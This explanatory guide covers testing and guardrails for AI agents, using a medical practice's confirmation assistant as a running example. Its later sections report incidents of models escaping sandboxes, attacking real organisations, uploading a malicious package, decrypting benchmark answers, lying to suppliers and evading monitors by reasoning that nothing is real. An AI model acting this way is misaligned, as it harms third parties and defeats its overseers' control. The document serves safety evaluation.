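| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100. The safety score deducts penalties for breaking rules, so a score of 85 doesn't mean that 85% of runs were safe.

The optional predictor lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM. GLM's fall of 1.9 points could be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, but Qwen's score without a predictor varied from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs. Qwen's fall is more convincing because it happened with three different predictors, by 3.4 points when Qwen predicted for itself, 5.9 with Gemini and 4.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

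One possible reason is that agents took a low predicted risk as permission. In one log, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report. The predictor found no violations, so the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. In other logs, agents without a predictor thought of the risks themselves, and one switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. A few logs can't show how common either behaviour is. On the office tasks, agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but they corrected only 0% to 20% of unsafe actions, depending on the model.

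The gate raised all four safety scores on the office tasks, but GLM completed noticeably less of its work. The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as the arrangement without a predictor on the office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. It also fell by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen and 1.5 for GPT-5.6-Terra, though these two drops may be noise.

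In one household log, a gate blocked an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip, then let the same action through on the second attempt. After the first attempt, the predictor recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. On the second attempt, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The practice's blocked tasks should therefore include repeated requests, to check that the gate doesn't let through an unchanged message it has already blocked.

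The predictions were often poor. Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict from recorded runs whether the current action or a later one would break a rule. Accuracy was often high even when recall, the share of real risks that a model flags, was low. If five actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. Recall also tended to fall for later steps, although catching delayed harm is the main reason to use prediction.

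The researchers then tested whether the agents used the content of the predictions. They replaced the gate's explanations with irrelevant text but kept its judgement of whether each action was risky. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Gemini's scores both fell. For Qwen, at least, much of the protection seems to have come from the gate blocking actions, while the explanations helped it finish the work.

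In another version they reversed the gate's judgements, so that it blocked actions it would normally have allowed and allowed those it would have blocked. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion, while Qwen scored 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for completion. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

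### Trying an action in a copy first

The same study tested an alternative in which the gate sees what an action actually does:

1. It makes a separate copy of the current state.
2. It carries out the proposed action in the copy.
3. It checks the result against the safety rules.
4. It allows the action in the live environment, or returns the result to the agent and asks for a revision.

The paper reports results for this version with three models on the office tasks. Each cell shows the safety score followed by the completion score.

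| Agent's model | No predictor | Prediction gate | Test in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

Testing in a copy helped Gemini a great deal without reducing its completion score. For Qwen and GLM, it was about as safe as the prediction gate. Some violations still occurred, partly because the method checks one action at a time. For example, opening a patient's record may be harmless, but the assistant may quote it to someone else three steps later. The method also catches only what the safety rules cover.

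At the practice, the harness could first send each message on a copy of the mail server and check which mailboxes receive it. This would reveal an unexpected "reply to all" or a wrongly autocompleted address. The appointment might change after the test, so the harness has to check the calendar again just before the real send, and send exactly the message it tested. Testing on a copy adds little for the confirmation tool, which already takes the address and time from the practice's records. It would be more useful if the practice later gave the assistant a general send tool.

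### Checking retrieved memories

A different guardrail looks for trouble before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who measured how stored memories cause unsafe replies, also built a monitor that examines what the harness has retrieved:

1. It lists the people and details mentioned in the new message and in each retrieved memory.
2. It compares the lists to see whether a memory concerns a different person or situation.
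3. It adds information about the retrieval, such as the age of each memory and how closely it matched the message.
4. It predicts whether the reply will contain a violation caused by memory.
5. If so, the harness removes the suspect memories, has the model answer without memory, or passes the case on for checking.

The monitor's recall was 0.970 on the artificial medical practice and 0.984 on the university registrar's office, so it missed very few violations. Its F1 scores were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of warnings that are correct:

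F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so P = F1 × R/(2R − F1)

This gives a precision of about 0.54 for the medical practice and 0.40 for the registrar, meaning that nearly half of the warnings were false for the practice and about 60% for the registrar. These values are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

The true precision is probably lower still, because the study scored the monitor against automatic violation labels. Human checkers confirmed only 62% of those labels on the medical data and 29% on the registrar's data. If the same proportions hold for the monitor's correct warnings, its true precision was about 0.33 on the medical data and 0.12 on the registrar's. Recall is much less affected, since the monitor still caught roughly 95% of the real violations even if every labeled violation it missed was real.

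Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a quarter of the medical test cases contained a violation. A recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.54 would then mean that the monitor flagged about 28% of the harmless cases. At that rate, if only two of the practice's 120 daily e-mails led to a violation, the monitor would produce about 35 warnings a day, 33 of them false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what a warning triggers. Reading 33 extra messages would take up much of the receptionist's time. But if the harness responds by having the model answer without memory, a false alarm only makes the draft less personal, so the monitor is reasonable for drafting. Confirmations don't need it if the practice has already switched memory off for them.

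### Guardrails that miss the same errors

If one guardrail misses 10% of wrong messages, it is natural to add a second. Two guardrails that each miss 10% will jointly miss 10% × 10% = 1%, but only if their errors are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If both always miss the same messages, the second factor is 1 and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. This could happen at the practice if the confirmation tool and a later address check both rely on the patient's record, because a wrong address in the record would get past both.

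Errors can also overlap simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of wrong messages are easy to spot and each guardrail misses 2.5% of them, while 20% are hard and each misses 40% of those. Each guardrail still misses 10% overall. But even if their errors are independent within each group, they jointly miss

0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25%

This is more than three times the 1% that the simple multiplication suggests.

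The practice can measure how often both guardrails miss the same message by giving the same 200 wrong messages to each one separately. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, about two messages should get past both. If eight do, the joint miss rate is 4%. To support a claim that the rate is 1% or lower, the practice would need to test about 300 varied wrong messages and find that none got past both guardrails.

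Guardrails are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. For example, the confirmation tool uses the calendar, while a text search for other patients' reference numbers uses only the finished message. After its July incident, OpenAI similarly concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

A human reviewer's errors may not be independent of the automatic check's errors. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the automatic check missed 11% of dangerous commands and the paid testers approved 86.4%. If those errors were independent, using both would have let through about 9.5%, hardly better than the automatic check alone. The result could be worse if people relax because they know software has already checked the request. The practice should therefore test the receptionist and the software together, giving the receptionist the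 same information she would have in the real office.

### Would OpenAI's safeguards have caught the July attack?

Laboratories often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. If a filter blocks every request to write an exploit, the test shows that the filter works on those requests but not whether the model could have written one. But a test with the safeguards off doesn't show how well they work, regardless of whether the model does anything dangerous. Laboratories can still use any dangerous behaviour they find to test the safeguards afterwards.

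The ExploitGym runs that led to the Hugging Face break-in were capability tests of this kind. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It offers four pieces of evidence of varying strength.

The first is that its cybersecurity safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym output. But writing exploits is the assigned task in ExploitGym, so a filter for exploit work should flag even an agent that follows its instructions. Flagging that output doesn't show that the filter can distinguish an assigned exercise from an attack on another company.

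Another is an evaluation that OpenAI created after the incident, in which a production harness and system prompt could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its report names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. The comparison changed the prompt and harness together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from enforced controls. If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to all of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have joined. The reduction might have prevented the collaboration, or one agent might still have started a message board that drew in others.

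OpenAI also ran its auto-review model on records of the incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is the most direct evidence about a guardrail on actions. Catching most of these actions is probably enough to end a run early if the first flag stops it, but if each flag blocks only one action, the dangerous actions the model misses still go through. A replay also can't show what the agents would have tried after being blocked.

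OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But that system is newer than the incident, and OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour in its review of past runs. Detecting the incident that prompted the improvements is weak evidence that the monitors would detect the next one.

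OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for any of these safeguards. A monitor that flags the July runs may also flag thousands of ordinary ones. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not test OpenAI's claim. Checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside their scope, and they did not see the report before publication.

Some production safeguard would quite likely have raised an alarm, because the activity lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents. It is much less certain that the alarm would have stopped them, since the alert of 27 June did not. A stronger test would run the agents with the safeguards on, against invented targets on a closed network, and include ordinary tasks to count false alarms. OpenAI would have to finalize the monitors before seeing the test cases.

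After a severe alert, OpenAI staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on stopping evaluations automatically if nobody responds. The practice can likewise keep held messages from going out until the receptionist releases them. Its guardrail test should include an afternoon when she is away, to check that held messages stay unsent.

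## Judging whether sandbox behaviour predicts behaviour outside

Suppose the assistant has sent 3,000 correct confirmations to invented patients in the copied office, and its guardrails have stopped every planted error. The practice's claim still relies on a transfer assumption, that the assistant will behave the same way in the real office, and none of the tests so far has checked it.

### Why results may not carry over

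Sandbox copies of tools are usually simpler than the real ones. Simulated patients tend to answer the question the assistant asked, while a real patient may reply to a three-month-old message about something else. Test histories are also short, and an agent that follows an instruction in a small inbox may fail to follow it in a full one, as Summer Yue's did.

The copy also lacks the consequences of the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant confirms the wrong date, no patient turns up on the wrong day and sends an angry e-mail, so the test doesn't show how the assistant deals with the error.

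These differences can also make the assistant look worse than it would in ordinary use. Testers fill a sandbox with awkward cases, so its error rate there may be higher. Singh and colleagues treat fidelity as relative to the claim being tested, so some differences don't matter. For example, a sandbox calendar doesn't need to look realistic if it returns the right slots.

But even a perfect copy can mislead if the model recognises that it is in a test and acts differently because of it.

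### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it suspects someone is watching, or badly because it expects no consequences. It can also exploit the knowledge that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

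The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search the model's written reasoning for signs of it. The grading rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even hedged remarks, such as "this might be a test". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Searching the written reasoning misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

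Another method is to ask. Li and colleagues show a model the transcript of a conversation and put up to five questions to it about whether the conversation came from a test. With K questions, the transcript's score is

P(eval) = (1/K) × Σ<sub>k</sub> v<sub>k</sub>

where v<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the model's answer to question k is "test" and 0 if it is "real use". Three "test" answers out of five give a score of 0.6. The researchers then calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

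Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models may have beaten chance partly by recognising the kind of work, because the tests in the collection lean towards short questions and the real transcripts towards coding sessions.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity in six models, and it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six.

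Anthropic's latest figures also come from internal measurements. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts from the company's automated behaviour tests, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. These figures aren't comparable with the 20.6% from 2025, which counted written remarks.

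cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. This gap makes the model's good results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. As Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The low rate could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

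The rates also depend on the sandbox. In another set of escape scenarios, which Anthropic published in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 tried to cross the boundary in 0% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Mythos 5 did worse in both sets, but each model's rate differed between them. A comparison between two versions of the practice's assistant is therefore likely to transfer better than a figure such as "1% errors".

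Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The practice needs to know whether its assistant acts differently when it recognises a test, and measuring recognition alone can't show that.

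### What Anthropic's models made of real systems

The Anthropic incidents, in which an open connection let Claude models attack real organisations during security exercises, were an accidental test of whether sandbox behaviour carries over to the outside world. The models had good reason to expect a simulation, but they were acting on the real internet.

Anthropic's September assessment relied partly on resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the log, gave it different evidence, and recorded whether it still took the harmful action. They also paused the logs to ask the models questions.

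| Model | What it said about the systems | What it did at signs that they were real | What changed its behaviour when resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Explained them away and continued | An unambiguous statement that the host was live |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet | Misread most, but stopped on recognising a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real |
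| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued | Signs that it had no authorisation |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Briefly raised doubts, then continued | No resampling |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions.

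The internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking. This was partly luck, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts when Anthropic restarted it from that point. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still be attacking after 120 actions about half the time. If its decisions were correlated, it might never stop. A single run that ends well is therefore weak evidence, and testers should repeat such runs from the critical point.

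Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company in 89% of its answers and claimed permission to access the system in 75%. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission, it always answered that it had none. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business barely changed how often it acted against the target (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

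### Why "it thought it was a simulation" excuses little

In July, Anthropic first attributed Claude's treatment of real systems as part of the exercise to the prompt, which described a simulation without internet access. By September it had revised this view, and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the evidence of Claude's own statements.

The excuse that the model believed its surroundings were simulated doesn't apply to Opus 4.7, which said its target was real, or to the early Opus 4.6, which never described its surroundings as simulated. It fits Mythos 5 best, but the resampling results count against it. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of reality raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time either way. If believing the target was simulated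 had been the reason for the action, weakening that belief should have made the action less common.

A model's sincere belief that it is in a sandbox would also be a poor justification for doing harm, because models can't reliably tell whether they are in one. Anthropic suggests that because much of training takes place in simulations, models may be inclined to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was correct, but acting on the same assumption in a real office would be harmful.

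A model's reasoning that nothing is real can also mislead monitors. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to such reasoning, and about 50% when it did not.

The models' assumption that they were in a simulation was reasonable at first. Security exercises commonly include realistic details, so one such detail is weak evidence that the internet is real. Suppose that one exercise in 1,000 is accidentally online, and that a certain kind of detail is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one such detail, the chance that the internet is real is only about 1%. After three independent ones, it is about 50%. The assumption became much less reasonable as Mythos 5 worked through hundreds of tool results.

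The models also responded to clear evidence. When a tool result showed that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. When the research model was given a command for abandoning the task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command it used didn't work. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued goals beyond the exercise or hid their actions.

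These findings also have limits. Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied heavily on language models to grade the answers. The edited logs already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged more of them. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The same uncertainty about belief affects the replicas Anthropic built afterwards. In its simulated security exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was. The replica overstates the danger if the models would have held back in a real situation, but it is a fair warning if they treat a task as simulated whenever it gets difficult, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. The replica's results alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

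### A simulated business and a real one

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, is one of the few groups to have run similar agents in both a simulation and the real world. Its Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine business that an agent runs alone. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

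| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Simulated | Anthropic staff, later also Wall Street Journal reporters |
| Length | A simulated year per run | About a month, then a longer second phase |
| Repetition | Five runs per model | One continuous history with changing models and tools |
| Help from people | None | Deliveries, restocking, approval of purchases and rescue from bad decisions |

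The real shop lost money in its first phase. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Sonnet 4 and 4.5, with better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The chief executive helped less, because it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

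Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench to test whether an agent stays coherent over long periods, and long-term coherence did turn out to be a weakness. Besides the claim about the blazer, Claudius and its chief executive sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Claudius also failed when people made unusual requests. It and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius offered an employee a security job below the minimum wage. It also announced that another employee had been elected chief executive, after a colleague claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for him. The most inventive opponents in the office were customers, whereas the current version of the simulation adds complications such as hostile suppliers and draws on lessons from real deployments, according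 to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

The latest simulated results differ. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version of the simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could e-mail each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

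The shopkeeper in the office was too generous, while the best performer in the simulation was ruthless. The comparison isn't controlled, because the simulation used newer models and gave them rivals, which the office shop did not have. The models may also have recognised that they were in a simulation. But someone planning the shop's safeguards from the simulation alone would have guarded against price-fixing and overlooked discounts for colleagues who kept asking.

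Real trials have their own distortions. Anthropic acknowledges that the shop's results improved partly because staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, and it brought in the reporters to apply new pressure. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. These serve the public, so results from an office full of AI researchers may not apply there either.

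### Replaying real tasks

The practice already has years of e-mail and the receptionist's replies. It can take 200 past requests, restore the calendar to its state when each one arrived, and let the assistant handle them in the sandbox. A colleague then compares the assistant's actions with the receptionist's. Because the sandbox contains no real patient data, someone first has to replace names, addresses and medical details consistently throughout each case.

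If the assistant fails more often on these e-mails than on the invented ones, the invented ones were too easy. The practice can also use each failure to identify a kind of message missing from its tests.

A replay is reliable only until the assistant does something the receptionist didn't do. If she offered Friday and the assistant offers Monday, the patient's real answer ("Friday is perfect") no longer makes sense. From that point, either a simulated patient has to take over or the tester scores only the first reply.

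It is also best to start from the patient's first message rather than mid-conversation. Li and colleagues tested a method that takes a real conversation and has a different model rewrite its last replies. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the model that had produced the original conversation still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test. The receptionist's style in earlier replies could likewise influence the assistant.

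Replaying old e-mails can't show how patients would have reacted to the assistant's own messages, or what problems would arise only once the assistant is in use, such as patients learning that a certain phrase gets them an earlier appointment.

### Varying the signs of artificiality

Some of the sandbox's safety measures are clues that it is a sandbox. For example, the fictitious patients all have email addresses at a domain the practice owns. To find out whether these clues change the agent's behaviour, the tester prepares two versions of each task that differ only in the clues. In the artificial version, the addresses share one domain and the patients have names like "Test Patient 14". In the realistic version, the patients have ordinary names and their addresses use several plausible domains, all registered by the practice.

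Suppose the tester runs 300 pairs, and ten give different results. The assistant fails only in the realistic version in nine of those pairs, and only in the artificial version in the other one. If the signs made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The tester would have good reason to think the artificial version makes the assistant look safer than it is.

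Anthropic's work with Opus 4.7 suggests varying signs of permission separately from signs of reality, because that model responded only to the signs of permission. The practice could add a line such as "do not contact by e-mail" to some patient records and see whether the assistant still e-mails a confirmation.

The tester can also use Li and colleagues' method of giving the model transcripts from the sandbox and the real office and asking which are tests. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the model has trouble telling the sandbox from the office, at least when asked directly.

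If both versions produce the same errors, the assistant may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, but it may also have recognised both versions as tests, or neither. The check can find a difference in behaviour, but it can't rule one out between the sandbox and the real office.

### Running the assistant beside the receptionist

In parallel running, the agent receives real work at the same time as a person, but the harness records the agent's actions without carrying them out. At the practice, the assistant reads each e-mail and calls the confirmation tool. The harness saves the message instead of sending it, and the receptionist answers the patient as usual.

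1. The tool has to report success, because a refusal would change what the assistant does next.
2. If the assistant looks in the sent folder, the harness shows it a separate copy that includes the saved message.
3. The receptionist must not see the assistant's version before she writes her own. In the current arrangement she edits its drafts, so her replies aren't an independent comparison.
4. After each e-mail, the harness discards the assistant's simulated changes and returns to the real calendar.

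This removes most of the test's artificiality because the patients, their wording and the calendar are all real. But it also brings real patient data into the test, so the practice has to check the isolation again, especially whether the harness holds every message.

Parallel running can't show the consequences of the assistant's actions, because patients answer the receptionist's messages and any exchange after the first reply follows from her decisions. Parallel running also doesn't show what she would do once the assistant took over, such as whether she would keep checking the sent folder.

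### Comparing error rates

Parallel running allows two comparisons. One is between the assistant and the receptionist on the same e-mails. A colleague grades both sets of replies without knowing who wrote which. The types of error matter as much as the totals. If each makes ten errors in 600 e-mails, but the receptionist's are wrong times and the assistant's are messages to the wrong patient, the assistant is much more dangerous.

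The other comparison, between the assistant's error rate in the sandbox and its rate on real e-mail, tests the transfer assumption directly but needs a lot of data. Suppose the assistant makes three errors in 300 sandbox confirmations (1%) and 12 in 600 parallel ones (2%). The difference is one percentage point, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 2.6, so the rate may have doubled or not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 1% to 2%, the practice would need about 2,300 confirmations of each kind. At 40 a day, the parallel half would take nearly 12 working weeks.

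The practice can test the coverage assumption sooner by checking whether each error in the parallel run could have happened in the sandbox. A single error that couldn't have happened there shows that the assumption was wrong. For example, the assistant might confuse a patient with her late mother, whose record is still open, when the sandbox has no open records for dead patients.

Equal error rates inside and outside the sandbox would support the claim that sandbox behaviour predicts behaviour outside, but only for the e-mails that arrived during the comparison. They wouldn't show whether this holds during a flu season, for a new version of the model, or for kinds of mistakes too rare to have occurred.

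Even expert evaluators rely on experience from actual use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage, it agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The practice can gain such experience only by letting some confirmations reach patients, so it has good reason to start with a small number.

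## Deciding whether to widen autonomy, and when to withdraw it

By this point the practice manager has test scores from the copied office, guardrail results and a few weeks of parallel running. Some of this evidence is strong and some is thin. She has to use all of it to decide whether the assistant may send confirmations to real patients without approval.

### The weakest-link rule

An average would let strong evidence hide a gap. Singh and colleagues instead grade each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and treat evidence that nobody can assess as absent. For a deployment claim D, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions that the claim can't do without, and e(d) is the grade for dimension d. The claim as a whole gets the lowest of these grades:

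E(D) = min<sub>d∈Rel(D)</sub> e(d)

One missing piece therefore sinks the claim, and improving anything except the lowest grade changes nothing.

They apply the rule to software that detects attacks on water treatment plants. Its developers might test it on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real sensors and controllers, and find that it catches most of a recorded set of attacks. The evidence is strong on six dimensions, including containment and logging, and moderate on physical realism. It is weak on the range of attacks and on whether the results carry over to other plants. The claim that the software will protect a real plant is therefore weak. A more realistic testbed wouldn't change that, but testing the software against new attacks and at a second plant might. The tests support the narrower claim that the software detects most of these attacks on this testbed.

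The practice's grades, with invented results, might look like this:

| Evidence | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Strong | The harness, mail server and network records agree |
| Limits on damage | Strong | The hourly cap and the sending delay worked in every test |
| Guardrails | Moderate | No misses in 300 wrong tool calls, but people invented most of them |
| Coverage | Moderate | Old e-mails revealed two kinds of message that the tests lacked |
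| Transfer | Weak | Only 100 confirmations in parallel running |

The claim that the assistant can safely send all confirmations alone is weak. Two more months of parallel running would help, but another thousand sandbox runs wouldn't.

The result depends heavily on which dimensions count as necessary. Singh and colleagues take the list from technical standards where these exist, as they do for road vehicles. No such standard covers agents that use tools, so Singh and colleagues use a list of threats instead and accept that this makes the verdict easier to dispute. A manager who wants a "yes" could leave transfer off the list, so she should write the list before anyone assigns grades.

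The rule also doesn't account for how one safeguard can make up for another. Specialists who assess the credibility of simulations considered combining their scores like this but decided to keep them separate. Singh and colleagues defend the rule as a deliberately cautious lower bound, because readers tend to read too much into sandbox results.

After a low grade, the manager can narrow the claim instead of rejecting it. The evidence may be too weak for 40 unsupervised confirmations a day but good enough for ten, if the receptionist reads each one during the ten-minute delay.

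### From a fixed test to monitored use

Singh and colleagues describe six stages of evaluation. Each one drops a simplifying assumption and brings a new risk. The table leaves out the stage that connects physical devices because the practice doesn't need it.

| Stage | At the practice | Assumption it drops | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | Fixed e-mails and graded replies | None; this is the starting point | Testers learn nothing about longer exchanges |
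| Simulation | Mock calendar and simulated patients | That nothing reacts to the assistant | Simulated patients may behave unlike real ones |
| Production software in a test environment | The real harness and mail software in the copied office | That mock services behave like the real ones | A link to live systems by mistake |
| Supervised trial | Real patients, with the receptionist reading every confirmation before it leaves | That real people and routines match the test | Harm to patients and exposure of their data |
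| Monitored deployment | The assistant sends alone, and staff check samples | That testing ends at release | Alerts that staff ignore or don't act on |

Parallel running falls between the third and fourth rows.

A later stage doesn't replace an earlier one. A month of supervised sending may include no hostile e-mails, whereas the sandbox tests include them on purpose. The weakest-link rule also applies between stages, so strong sandbox results support a claim about real patients only as far as the practice has shown that such results carry over to them.

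### How many wrong messages the practice can accept

The number of harmful messages an error limit allows depends on how many messages the assistant sends. At a larger practice whose assistant sent 200 e-mails a day, an upper limit of 1% would allow up to two harmful messages a day, and a limit of 0.1% would allow up to one every five days. For the three-doctor practice, the same limits allow up to two a week and one every five weeks. The true rates may be much lower, but the manager should assume they could be this high and decide whether she could accept that.

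The manager has to decide for herself how many errors are acceptable, because statistics can't settle that. She may accept one confirmation of the wrong appointment every five weeks if the receptionist makes about as many mistakes. A message to the wrong patient is worse, and she may not want to accept any. Clean runs can't prove that the rate is zero, however many there are, so she also has to reduce the harm such a message could do. If the fixed text gives only a date and time, without the doctor's name or the reason for the visit, a stranger learns very little from it.

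### A procedure for widening

1. Before the trial, the manager writes down the claim, the necessary evidence, the acceptable number of each kind of error and the length of the trial.
2. She names the person who will decide. This shouldn't be whoever gains the most time from a "yes". A doctor who wasn't involved in the tests writes the best case against going ahead, and the decision-maker answers it in writing.
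3. She widens one limit. The assistant may now send ten confirmations a day, with the same tools, recipients and memory settings as before. As with the feedback loops, changing one thing at a time shows where any new errors come from.
4. The receptionist reads every message in the queue. An error that she cancels in time still counts as an error.
5. At the end, the decision-maker compares the results with the written criteria and widens the limit further, keeps it or reverses it. The permission expires on a set date unless somebody renews it.

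The second step matters because warnings are easy to set aside when a deadline is close, and an objection that the decision-maker must answer is harder to ignore than an e-mail. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reports that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the summer's incidents that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing.

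Suppose the criterion for moving from ten confirmations a day to 40 is 300 in a row without an error, which takes six weeks. The chance of passing depends on the assistant's true error rate:

| True error rate | Chance of 300 correct confirmations in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

The rule stops most bad assistants, but it also holds back a good one about a quarter of the time. That is reasonable here, because when a good assistant fails, the practice loses only a few more weeks of the receptionist's time. However, the manager shouldn't keep restarting the count after each error until the assistant passes, because even a poor assistant will pass with enough attempts.

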